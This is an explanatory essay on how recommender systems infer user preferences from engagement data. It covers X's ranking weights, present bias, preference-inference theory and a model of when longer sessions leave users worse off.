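# Inferring what users want when their preferences are inconsistent, and what this means for optimising engagement

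## How systems learn what people want from what they do

A recommender system is software that chooses what to show a person from more posts, videos, songs or news stories than they could ever get through. Most large platforms choose by learning from records of what people have done. Engagement means those recorded actions, such as clicks, likes, comments, watch time and session length, and engagement optimisation means choosing what to show in order to increase them. Some chatbots learn in a similar way, from users' approval and from whether users come back. The method assumes that people do what they want to do, which is true of some choices but not others. Where it is false, a system can raise engagement and leave its users worse off, even if the people who run it want only to serve them.

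Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain the failure with a bowl of potato chips. A guest at a party empties the bowl almost without noticing, and the host concludes that the guest likes chips and refills it. The host may be right, but the guest may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away, even while reaching into it. In that case, refilling it makes things worse. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been fine, but an empty bowl gives the host much the same evidence in both cases.

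### From predicted actions to a ranked feed

To rank a feed, a system gathers candidate items, predicts how likely this particular user is to take each of several actions on each item, multiplies every prediction by a weight, adds up the results, and sorts the items by the total. Engineers call the formula in the middle the value function. In its simplest form it is

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P("not interested") + …

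where each P is a probability that a model has estimated for one user and one item, and each w is a number that the company has set.

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it published the working weights of its "For You" feed in August 2026. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld some parts, including the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. According to X, one component fetches posts from accounts the user follows, another finds posts from everybody else, and a single model predicts engagement for both. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, reports that the system considers a few thousand candidate posts per request and makes about sixty predictions for each. Fifty posts remain after scoring, and 35 reach the feed.

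Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the August weights. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, and copying the link to pass it on 20. Unwelcome actions had negative weights: −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author, and −234 for reporting the post. Each weight multiplies the chance that this viewer will take the action, not how many other people have already done so. Readers of the code who divided 234 by 0.5 were therefore wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a note to the code saying so. On average a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a very large weight it would hardly affect the score.

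Here is a small example with three of those weights and invented probabilities. Both posts come from accounts the user follows.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P("not interested") | Score with reply weight 5 | Score with reply weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photographs | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.107 | 0.077 |
| A columnist's jibe at the user's home town | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.140 | −0.010 |

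For the photographs the sum is 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 − 43.2 × 0.001, or about 0.107. For the jibe it is 0.020 + 0.250 − 0.130, or 0.140, so the jibe ranks first. Cutting the reply weight alone from 5 to 2 would put the photographs well ahead, and the order flips at a weight of about 4.2. The user's habits and the accuracy of the model's predictions are the same in both cases. The only difference is the reply weight, which somebody at the company chose and which is in effect a judgement about how strongly a reply indicates what the user wants.

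This problem occurred in practice at X. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait, meaning posts that provoke people into responding, because angry replies brought users more of the same. X responded by raising the reply weight for friends' posts. Bier called this a 15x boost, but on JOPR's reading, the published code adds 15 to the base weight of 5 for original posts between people who follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large. With a reply weight of 20, the photographs in the example would score 0.257 and overtake the jibe, whose own score would not change. Bier says that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude, but Engadget's writer saw no such drop in their own feed.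 Both are weak evidence, since one is an insider's claim and the other is a single reader's impression.

After computing the sum, X lowers the scores of an author's second and third posts so that one prolific account does not fill the screen, and it multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75. If the columnist had been a stranger, that multiplier alone would have lowered the jibe's score to 0.105, just below the photographs. The full formula on a large platform often has hundreds of extra terms, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a workshop with staff from seven major platforms. "The feed ranks by engagement" is therefore a fair description of the core of the formula, but an incomplete one overall.

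The core formula is common. A TikTok staff document that leaked in 2021 gives a similar one, with terms for predicted likes, comments, playing time and plays, though it describes the equation as highly simplified, Gizmodo reported. The weights keep changing. At Twitter in 2023, a predicted reply counted for as much as 27 predicted retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. By August 2026 the ratio was 5 to 1. The August weights have since changed too. Mick, who follows each release of the code, found in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the "not interested" weight was −47.52 by late September and −55.72 in a later version.

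### From actions to preferences

These calculations predict behaviour. Inferring what users want from their behaviour requires a further assumption, that people choose what they want. A preference inferred this way is called a revealed preference. Platforms seldom state the assumption, but it is easy to find. Meta's *Ranking and content* tells Facebook's users that their likes, comments and views help the company to predict "what's meaningful to you". The company is predicting further likes, comments and views, and assuming that these reflect what users find meaningful.

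The assumption that people's behaviour shows what they want is attractive partly because behavioural data are plentiful. Every scroll leaves a record, whereas a survey reaches a small fraction of users and of the items they see. The data are also easy to collect, because nobody has to stop and answer questions, and hard for users to fake. A person may tell a researcher that he prefers documentaries because it sounds better, but his viewing history will still show an evening spent on action films. Publishers, however, can game the signal. Cunningham and colleagues cite a Facebook finding from 2019 that non-Americans, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American identity-based pages and groups, chiefly by reposting copied material that had already drawn high engagement. The clicks were genuine, but they were a poor guide to which publishers deserved an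 audience.

The assumption that people's behaviour reveals what they want often works. In a poster on their paper, Kleinberg and colleagues remark that the calculus tutorial with the most views might be the best one, while clickbait can collect views and have little value. Ranking by predicted engagement also increases engagement, as companies hope. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the following three months. If behaviour reveals preference, these users were getting less of what they wanted. But time spent is itself behaviour, so the result can't show whether they wanted to spend that extra time.

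An alternative to inferring preferences from behaviour (revealed preferences) is to ask people what they want (stated preferences), whether about one post ("was this worth your time?") or about the product in general. Stated and revealed preferences can differ for mundane reasons, such as a badly worded question or a wish to look good. They can also differ because the person wants different things at different times. Preferences are inconsistent, as the term is used here, when they differ between moments or states of mind, so that a person's choices conflict with what they want on reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues point to research on groceries and rented films, with ice cream and action films as the things people "want" and vegetables and documentaries as the things they feel they "should" have. Surveys do not necessarily capture what people want on reflection, since people can answer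 them as carelessly as they scroll, and it is disputed whether reflective preferences should take priority.

Kleinberg and colleagues call the impulsive decision-maker within a user system 1 and the reflective one system 2. When someone is eating chips, system 2 has a number in mind, perhaps none, but system 1 takes the next chip however many the person has already eaten. They explicitly set aside the further meaning psychologists attach to these terms, and their argument doesn't require two literal systems in the head. They treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones, and use that assumption to build a formal model of when longer sessions stop being a good sign.

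Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, uses the psychology to argue that the errors favour impulse over considered judgement. Fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and more alike from person to person, which makes them easier to predict, so a system trained to predict behaviour will learn them best. If this is right, more data will not average out the bias, because the system will just get better at predicting impulses. The paper offers a framework and a research agenda, so it gives a reason to look for this bias but does not measure it. The argument also cannot hold for every signal. Copying a link and sending it to a friend takes some deliberate effort, and participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe thought that effortful actions such as bookmarking were better predictors of who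 would keep using the product than quick ones were.

### Misreading users, or working against them

People who regret the time they spend on a platform usually attribute it to misaligned incentives, since an advertising business earns money from another hour of scrolling whether or not the user is glad of it afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues argue more generally that a firm can gain by making users better off or by taking value from them, and that regretted use may be a sign of the second.

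Their own explanation is different. They show that a platform whose only aim is to increase its users' utility (what a person gains from using the product, minus what they give up to do so) can still choose badly, because it sees only behaviour and treats behaviour as preference. Suppose a charity took over a feed and ran it without advertisements or shareholders. It would have no motive to exploit users, but it would have the same logs. If its engineers trained the ranking on clicks and watch time, they would keep serving content that users find hard to resist but don't benefit from, just as the previous owners did. Lerman similarly calls the misalignment "functional, not intended".

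If the problem is incentives, the remedies include subscriptions, competition and law. A system that misreads its users needs better evidence about what they want and a ranking formula that uses it, and changing its ownership or business model would not be enough. Misreading is the main subject here, partly because it would persist without the profit motive and partly because designers can work on it directly.

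Both explanations can be true of the same company, and they probably reinforce each other. A firm that earns more when users stay longer has little reason to look for evidence that they regret the time. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even someone who thinks profit is most of the problem needs a sound model of how users behave, because regulators have to decide which practices to restrict, and autoplay may be harmless for one kind of material and harmful for another.

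### Four things "the objective" can mean

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can pursue a measure such as engagement. When critics say that a platform maximises engagement and the platform denies it, the two may be talking about different decisions.

| Level | What the company does with the measure | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal ("topline") | Sets it as the target for the whole firm or a team | Daily active users, revenue |
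| Long-run team goal ("holdback") | Compares users who got a team's changes with a group who did not, usually over 6 to 12 months | Change in daily active users, views or quality |
| Launch test | Decides whether to release one feature, usually after 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Term in the value function | Scores each item for each user | Predicted click, predicted quality |

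A single TikTok document from 2021 illustrates both the top and the bottom of the table. Carrigan (2021), in *The suprisingly familiar character of the TikTok algorithm*, reports that the "ultimate goal" was to increase daily active users through retention (whether and how often people come back) and time spent per visit. The formula that scored videos used likes, comments and plays, on the theory that more of these would increase daily users and retention, which the formula did not include.

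Theories of that kind can fail, and whether a company notices depends on what it measures and for how long. In 2012 YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and began to maximise a mixture of clicks and watch time. By YouTube's account, clicks fell in the short term and retention rose in the long term. It later demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks watch time was down by 0.5%, which would have counted against the change in an ordinary launch test, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook tested the reverse by giving a random group of users a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that demote clickbait and similar material. After a month those users were more active on most measures, with views up by about 0.4%, but after two years they were less active. Cunningham and colleagues collected these cases from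 published accounts, books and leaked files, so the detail is thin. In each case, though, a team that relied on the early result would have made the wrong choice by the company's own standard.

Running tests for longer does not fully correct the misreading, because only some people drift away from products they regret using. The late figures in these cases, like the early ones, are counts of activity, so a person who returns every day for two years to a feed she wishes she could put down raises the two-year figure as much as someone who loves it.

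## Deciding which preferences count, and why behaviour cannot settle it

When a person's choices conflict, a designer who wants to serve that person has to decide which to follow. Economists think that, under certain conditions, a large enough record of behaviour can settle this.

Revealed-preference theory, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, requires choices to be consistent across situations. If someone picks a film when she could have gone to bed, she should not pick bed on another occasion when she could have watched the film. If her choices pass this test over enough different sets of options, a single ranking accounts for all of them, and an observer can infer it from her behaviour. Her behaviour can also reveal inconsistency, but it cannot show that consistent choices are good for her, since a person can make the same mistake every night.

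### Present bias

People regularly fail the consistency test because of present bias, which means they give extra weight to whatever is happening now compared with everything that comes later. This differs from ordinary impatience, which can be consistent. If every day of delay shrinks the value of an outcome by the same percentage, a person who prefers the larger and later of two rewards will still prefer it as both draw near. Economists call this exponential discounting, and according to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), it is the only form of discounting that keeps preferences consistent over time.

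The usual formula for present bias, which David Laibson's 1997 paper *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* made standard in economics, adds one number to the exponential version and is known as quasi-hyperbolic discounting:

value = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

Here u₀ is the utility a person gets now, u₁ is what she gets one period later, and so on. The number δ is the ordinary discount factor for each period of delay, and β, which lies between 0 and 1, further discounts all future utility. When β is 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting.

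In this example, with invented figures, a user can watch an hour of short videos at eleven tonight or go to bed. Watching is worth 6 to her tonight, the tiredness it causes is worth −9 to her tomorrow, and going to bed is worth 0. Her β is 0.5, and her δ is 1 because a day is too short for ordinary discounting to matter.

| When she decides | Value of the videos | Value of bed | What she chooses |
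|---|---|---|---|
| 4 p.m. | 0.5 × (6 − 9) = −1.5 | 0 | Bed |
| 11 p.m. | 6 − 0.5 × 9 = 1.5 | 0 | Videos |

At four o'clock the pleasure and the tiredness are both in the future, so β shrinks them by the same proportion and the tiredness outweighs the pleasure. By eleven the pleasure is immediate and β shrinks only the tiredness, so her preference reverses even though she has learned nothing new. With these values, any β below two thirds produces the same reversal. A β of 1 would give −3 at both times, and she would go to bed.

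A defender of revealed preference could reply that she has not contradicted herself, because videos now and videos in seven hours' time are different goods. This removes the contradiction, but only by treating the same hour of video as a new good whenever the time changes. No sequence of choices could then count as inconsistent, and a platform could no longer use what she did at eleven to infer what she wants at four.

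### Choices made in different states of mind

A log of plays records only what people choose at the moment of watching. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, studied a business that also recorded what people chose in advance. Customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented out DVDs by post, kept a queue of films they wanted to receive. Adding a film to the queue was a choice for the future, and picking a disc from the pile at home was a choice for that evening. The customers studied paid a flat monthly fee for three discs at a time and could keep them as long as they liked, so the return dates roughly indicate which films they watched first. The data cover 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals over four months of 2006.

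The researchers paid 145 American volunteers to rate a sample of films on how much people want to watch them and how much people feel they should, then used genre, age and other features to extend the scores to the whole catalogue. The same customer kept a film about 2% longer if it was one standard deviation closer to the "should" end. At the extremes, the estimates imply that a customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 war documentary, a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Customers sometimes returned two consecutive rentals in the opposite order to the one they had requested. This happened 13.3% of the time when the first film was more of a "should" than the second, and 11.3% of the time when it was less of one.

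People may seldom feel like watching a documentary and sensibly keep one ready for the evening when they do. Milkman and colleagues argue against this explanation because the link between a film's score and its holding time weakened by more than a third for each standard deviation of extra rental experience. They take this as a sign that people were correcting a mistake, although customers could also learn from experience that they are rarely in the mood for documentaries. In a separate survey of 121 renters who had returned films in the wrong order, 64.5% said that the lighter film had appealed more when they were choosing, while 31.4% said that they had been saving the serious one for the right mood. Present bias is probably at work here, but the effect is small in this setting. When the researchers analysed each customer separately, only 55% showed the predicted pattern.

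The film study varied when people choose, but how fast they choose may also matter. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) asked 981 Americans to pick four films from a list in which each recommendation carried an invented name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. In the rushed half of the experiment, participants had five minutes, were told this was not much, and watched a clock count down in milliseconds. The others had fifteen minutes and were told this was plenty. The researchers assigned names to films at random, so a preference for certain names could not reflect the films themselves. Unhurried participants chose films recommended by members of their own group 1.4 percentage points more often than other films, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. For rushed participants, the difference was 3.1 points.

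The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the unhurried choices and another on the rushed choices, and had both rank films for the same new users. The first placed own-group recommendations about one slot higher than others, and the second placed them 2.7 slots higher. So a designer who trained on quick choices would have built a more prejudiced product than one who trained on slow choices, even with the same films and the same kind of users.

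A second experiment, with 753 white men, supports this less well. Their preference for own-group names was 0.8 points when unhurried and 0.5 points when rushed, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Yet the algorithm trained on rushed choices still showed the larger gap, at 3.3 slots against 1.9. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many choices, which makes a faint tendency easier to detect, and that ranking can magnify it. But if rushing did not make these men's choices more biased, it is hard to see why it would cause the difference between the rankings. Agan (2025) planned a larger repeat, with 1,600 white men, in a trial registration also titled *Automating Automaticity*. That design could reliably detect only effects of at least 2.1 points, more than the 1.7-point difference between rushed and unhurried participants in the original experiment.

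Agan and colleagues also looked for the pattern on Facebook. They had 662 American users share their screens and rate, from 1 to 7, how much they wanted to see each of the friends' posts among the first sixty items in their News Feed. Posts by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 slots higher than posts by other friends that the user had rated just as highly. The researchers found no such gap in People You May Know, which suggests new friends and where users report thinking harder before they act. An audit of 200 users in India, which compared Hindus and Muslims, gave similar results. For a subsample of the Americans, own-group posts made up 44.7% of the ten posts that users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that Facebook showed, and 59.9% of the last ten that they had reacted to or commented on. The two Facebook products differ in much besides how quickly users make decisions,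 so the audit at best suggests that speed causes the gap. It is better evidence that what people react to can differ from what they say they want, but it doesn't establish which of the two a designer should believe.

### One click log and many explanations

More behavioural data may not settle which preferences count. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes the difficulty as working backwards from behaviour to the state of mind that produced it.

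The user with the late-night videos shows why this is hard. In the earlier account, the hour of videos benefits her by 6 and the next day's tiredness harms her by 9, but at eleven she counts that harm at half its weight. Now suppose instead that the harm is only 4.5, and that she weighs both correctly at eleven but doubles the harm when she plans ahead at four o'clock. In both accounts, she compares 6 with 9 at four and plans to go to bed, then compares 6 with 4.5 at eleven and watches. Her choices are the same, but the hour leaves her worse off by 3 in the first account and better off by 1.5 in the second.

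Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They model a person as a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any set of preferences, because one can always define a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of what the person wants.

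Suppose a log shows that a user watches every short video that plays between eleven and one on weeknights, but has never opened a documentary she saved on Sunday. The following explanations all fit the log.

| What she wants | How she decides | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|
| Short videos, more than sleep or the documentary | Picks what she wants most | More short videos |
| Sleep at eleven, and the documentary at the weekend | Gives in to whatever is playing | An easy way to stop |
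| The documentary | Has forgotten that she saved it | A reminder |
| Nothing in particular | Repeats a routine, whatever she wants | Nothing would make a difference |
| Above all, to avoid short videos | Always picks what she wants least | No short videos |

More data would rule out some of these accounts. If she ignores a reminder about the documentary, she has probably not just forgotten it. But each account has variants that also fit the new data, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. More logging and experiments could at most give a platform that knowledge.

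Nobody would believe that she wants nothing, or that she always picks what she wants least. Most of the paper explains why preferring simple explanations, as scientists do elsewhere, fails to exclude such accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it out. Any pair of preferences and planner that fits the behaviour also contains a description of that behaviour, since running the planner on the preferences produces it. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour alone. The absurd pairs come very close to that minimum, because "she does this, whatever she wants" adds almost nothing to the description. Neither does "she wants exactly what she does, and does what she wants", which is the revealed-preference assumption in its purest form. Choosing the simplest explanation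 would thus favour the reading that a designer is trying to check.

A realistic account must also include how strong each of this person's biases is in each kind of situation, and a description of her behaviour will not supply those figures. Even a correct account has an alternative that reverses all her preferences and is almost the same length, because it adds little more than two minus signs. If she wants sleep and follows a certain flawed procedure for getting what she wants, someone who wants to avoid sleep would behave the same way by applying that procedure to the negative of their own wishes.

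Parts of this argument are weaker than a theorem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that realistic accounts are more complex, and they support this with informal arguments. An obvious objection is that people recognise one another's lapses every day and often agree about them. They answer that people must share assumptions about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these assumptions do not come from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that any system that infers preferences must include some.

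Agan and colleagues propose a correction for ranking systems that assumes people's slower behaviour is closer to what they want. A platform would compare a quick behaviour, such as lingering on a post, with a slower one, such as commenting, learn which kinds of posts attract the quick behaviour disproportionately, and rank those posts lower. The assumption is probably often right, but replies may be an exception. Typing a reply takes more effort than tapping "like", yet X's former head of product blamed angry replies for ragebait.

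### Inferring preferences under an assumed bias

A designer who has to assume something may as well make the assumption explicit. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, show how to do this for present bias and false beliefs. They write a small program that simulates how a person would act given her preferences, her beliefs, the strength of her bias and some randomness. They then use Bayes' rule to work backwards from the observed actions, giving more weight to the combinations that predict those actions well.

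They use hyperbolic discounting, which is similar to the formula above, but an outcome at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. When k is 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her now. She also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but changes her mind when the thirtieth day arrives. Some of the simulated people are naive and expect to stick to their plans, while others are sophisticated and foresee that they will give in.

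The test case is a walk to lunch. A naive person who prefers the vegetarian café takes the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and goes in. A sophisticated person with similar preferences takes a longer route to avoid the shop. In one set of three walks, the same person ends up at a doughnut shop twice and takes the long route to the café once. Under a model without present bias, these walks imply that the person prefers doughnuts and that the trip to the café was a random mistake. The model of Evans and colleagues assigns a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café, because hardly anyone would take the detour except to avoid temptation.

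Assuming present bias thus lets an engineer give a rare deliberate act more weight than a frequent impulsive one. It can also put limits on quantities that no log records. Suppose the engineer assumes that the late-night user's β is 0.5. Her watching at eleven then shows only that the videos' benefit to her is more than half the harm from the tiredness they cause. If at four that afternoon she had also set a bedtime limit, the benefit must be less than the full harm. The harm is therefore between one and two times the benefit. Without the assumption of present bias, the two choices contradict each other.

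But 0.59 is not much better than a coin toss, and Evans and colleagues checked the model against other people's opinions. Of fifty volunteers who saw the same three walks, 54% thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points either way, so they may have been evenly split. When volunteers saw a single walk and knew nothing about the walker's tastes or knowledge, they more often explained it by ignorance or a liking for that particular doughnut shop than by temptation. Even perfect agreement would show only that the model matches people's ordinary assumptions about temptation. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard of comparison as a priority. The model also assumes that a person wants what she would choose without the discounting, and the standards of welfare that economists have proposed differ on that point.

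### Rival standards of welfare

Kleinberg and colleagues side with the long-run self, the reflective decision-maker they call system 2. For the late-night user, setting β to 1 gives 6 − 9 = −3, so by their standard the feed should help her stop. The standard is very useful in practice because it always gives an answer.

The long-run self differs from the self who wakes up tired at seven in the morning, when the pleasure is over and only the tiredness remains. She might regret the evening then even if the videos had been worth 12 to her, in which case staying up was a good decision by her own long-run accounting. A morning questionnaire about regret could therefore overstate the harm for the same reason that a play log understates it. Kleinberg and colleagues give her afternoon plan authority over her choices at night because the plan takes both the pleasure and the tiredness into account.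 But as the example with the exaggerated tiredness showed, her choices alone cannot confirm that the plan weighs them correctly.

B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), try to avoid choosing between selves. On their standard, one option is better for a person than another only if she never picks the other when both are available, in any situation that counts. The late-night user picks bed at four and videos at eleven, so neither is better for her by this standard. The standard can still rank some options, because at both times she would prefer an hour of videos she likes to an hour of duller ones. A platform could therefore use it to improve its choice of videos, but it gives no guidance about whether she should be watching at all, which is the question that matters for a company accused of keeping people up.

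Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard choices when evidence shows that the person misunderstood her options. If the app hid the time and she thought it was half past ten, her decision to continue would not count, and her preference for going to bed would stand. If she knew exactly what time it was, it is much less clear that she made a mistake. Calling temptation itself a mistake would mean adopting the long-run standard after all.

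*How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears et al., 2008) lists five conditions under which choices are less likely to match a person's real interests: passive choice, complexity, little personal experience, marketing by third parties, and consequences spread over time. A video that starts by itself at midnight involves at least the first and last of these, so a user's watching it is weaker evidence of what she wants than her choice of a paid subscription after a year's use. One remedy the paper discusses is to make people decide actively. A platform could stop autoplay and ask whether she wants another video. Her answer would be better evidence than her failure to stop the next video, although a present-biased person asked in the moment will still say yes, even after thinking about it.

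All these approaches assume that removing a person's errors leaves a coherent set of preferences. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that this need not be so. They argue that economists have pictured a rational chooser trapped inside a fallible psychological shell, and that nothing in psychology shows that such a chooser exists. Perfect reasoning would let a person draw correct conclusions from her desires, but it would not make her desires the same in every setting. Suppose the late-night user is a nurse. On a calm afternoon she thinks that sleep matters more. After a bad shift she thinks, just as clearly, that an hour of silly videos is the best part of her day. If neither judgement contains an error, there may be no fact about which she really prefers for even a better algorithm to discover.

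The objection is strong against anyone who claims to have measured a user's true preferences, but it is less help to someone who has to build the feed. Sugden proposes instead judging arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whatever they then choose. This supports offering the nurse an off switch, but it does not determine what she should see first when she opens the app.

### The charge of paternalism

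A company that acts on the long-run standard overrides what its users do in favour of what it thinks they want. Critics can object that the company knows too little about people's lives to do this well, and that how a person spends her evening is her own affair even when she spends it badly. Labels such as "should" also tend to reflect somebody's taste. In the film study, American volunteers with an average age of 25 decided which films counted as "should" films, and the Australian customers had no say. A company could also abuse the standard, for instance by deciding that cancelling a subscription is an impulse users need protection from.

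One reply is that a ranking always favours some preferences over others. A company that trains its feed on late-night viewing favours what users want late at night, even if nobody at the company thought of this as a decision. Engagement is therefore not neutral, but that gives no reason to think the company's judgement about its users would be better.

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein answer that the aim should be to make people better off as judged by themselves. Infante and colleagues' objection applies here too, because a person may judge differently at four in the afternoon and at eleven at night. The answer is more convincing when the person has given an instruction. If the nurse sets herself a limit in the afternoon and the app enforces it, the company does not have to guess what she wants.

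Colin Camerer and colleagues, in *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003), propose favouring measures that help people who make mistakes and place little burden on others. A second user might gain 6 from the same hour and lose only 2. Closing the feed at eleven would deprive him of a net gain of 4, whereas a prompt he could dismiss would take one tap. Milkman and colleagues found that customers delayed less as they gained experience, which is a further reason for restraint, since some people may learn to manage without help. But they also suggest that policymakers might protect inexperienced people from firms that understand present bias better than their customers do.

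However, a prompt that the second user can dismiss with a tap is just as easy for the nurse to dismiss, and at eleven o'clock she wants to. A limit that she cannot lift until morning would work better on most nights, but it would also apply on the night after a bad shift, when she may have good reason to want the hour.

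## Working out when more engagement leaves users worse off

A designer who accepts the long-run standard still has to decide whether a rise in engagement is good for users. Kleinberg and colleagues (*Management Science*, 2024) studied this question with a model of a single session. In the model, a well-meaning platform measures engagement by how long users' sessions last.

### A session in two phases

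A user scrolls through a feed one item at a time. As with the potato chips, her reflective system 2 wants only a limited number of items, while her impulsive system 1 reacts to each one. Four quantities describe the session.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | Value | What an item is worth to system 2, on average, while she still wants more | 3 |
| W | Outside option | What she could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere | 1 |
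| q | Span | The chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants to continue | 0.8 |
| p | Moreishness | The chance that an item makes system 1 take the next one without reflection | Varies |

One sentence in the paper describes q as the chance that system 2 is done, but in the formulas q is the chance that system 2 wants to continue.

At first she wants to be there. This phase has a 1 − q chance of ending after each item, so it lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, which is 5 in the example. Each item gives her 3, which is 2 more than she could have had elsewhere, so she gains 10 on average over the phase. Moreishness makes no difference yet, because both sides of her want the next item.

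Once she has had enough, she can leave only when an item fails to tempt system 1. The chance that she takes at least one unwanted item is p, the chance that she takes at least two is p², and so on, and these add up to an average of p/(1 − p). Unwanted items give her nothing and still cost her W each. Putting the two phases together gives

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

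System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking both phases into account. If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

Without temptation, p is zero and the unwanted phase disappears. If v and W stay the same, a longer session then means a happier user, and the revealed-preference assumption holds. With temptation, the length of a session no longer shows which phase produced it. In the example, a feed with p = 0.6 and q = 0.8 gives sessions of 6.5 items on average, and so does a feed with p = 0.8 and q = 0.6. The distribution of session lengths is also the same, because each session is the sum of two waiting times, and swapping p and q only swaps the two. But the user gains 8.5 from a session on the first feed and 1 from a session on the second. A platform couldn't tell these feeds apart by session length, however many sessions it recorded.

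### Raising moreishness until the user quits

The third column of this table shows what happens if the platform makes its content more tempting without changing anything else. In the fourth column, tempting items are also somewhat more enjoyable, so v rises from 3 to 3 + p. The user in the example might get more out of a lively video than a dull one, even on reflection.

| Moreishness (p) | Session length | Utility if v = 3 | Utility if v = 3 + p |
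|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.55 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 11.5 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 10/11 (about 0.909) | 15 | 0 | 4.5 |
| About 0.936 | 19.7 | She stays away | 0 |

When value is fixed at 3, every increase in moreishness lengthens the session and makes the user worse off. At p = 10/11 she no longer gains anything from the app, and any further increase makes her stop opening it. Engagement climbs steadily from 5 items to 15 and then drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey" and suggest it explains why people who announce they are deleting an account are often its heaviest users. They give no data for that observation, but in the model a user can be at her most engaged just before she leaves.

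The limit is 15 items because the 5 items she wants are worth 3 each, or 15 in total, and every item, wanted or not, takes time worth 1 to her. After 15 items, the time used is worth as much to her as the content. In general, the longest average session she will accept is v/(W(1 − q)). If the rest of her evening were worth twice as much, the limit would be 7.5 items, and if it were worth half as much, 30. A feed can therefore hold people longest when they have little else to do.

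In the fourth column, engagement and utility at first rise together. As p increases to about 0.55, sessions grow from 5 items to 6.2 and the user's utility grows from 10 to about 11.5. After that, the extra enjoyment no longer makes up for the unwanted items, and utility falls while sessions continue to lengthen. A platform that maximised engagement would go on to p = 0.936, where the user gains nothing. But a platform that removed all temptation would also serve her badly, since she is no better off at p = 0 than at p = 0.8. In the party example, the host should put out some chips but not refill the bowl automatically.

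### Why the two optima differ

Real platforms can rarely change one of these quantities alone. When they change what they show, moreishness, span and value all change together, in ways that nobody at the company observes. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations a platform can reach its content manifold. Each column of utilities in the table describes one manifold, and a platform that tests changes to its feed is exploring a manifold without knowing its shape.

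They prove that if the combination with the most engagement differs from the combination with the most utility, the engaging content must be more moreish or have both a longer span and a lower value.

To prove this, suppose that the most engaging content is no more moreish than the content that is best for the user. Its unwanted phase is then at most as long, so its sessions must be longer because the wanted phase is longer, which means that its span is higher. The user also loses no more in the unwanted phase than she would with the best content. Since she gains less overall, she must gain less from the wanted phase. That phase contains more items but yields less in total, so it yields less per item, which means that the value is lower.

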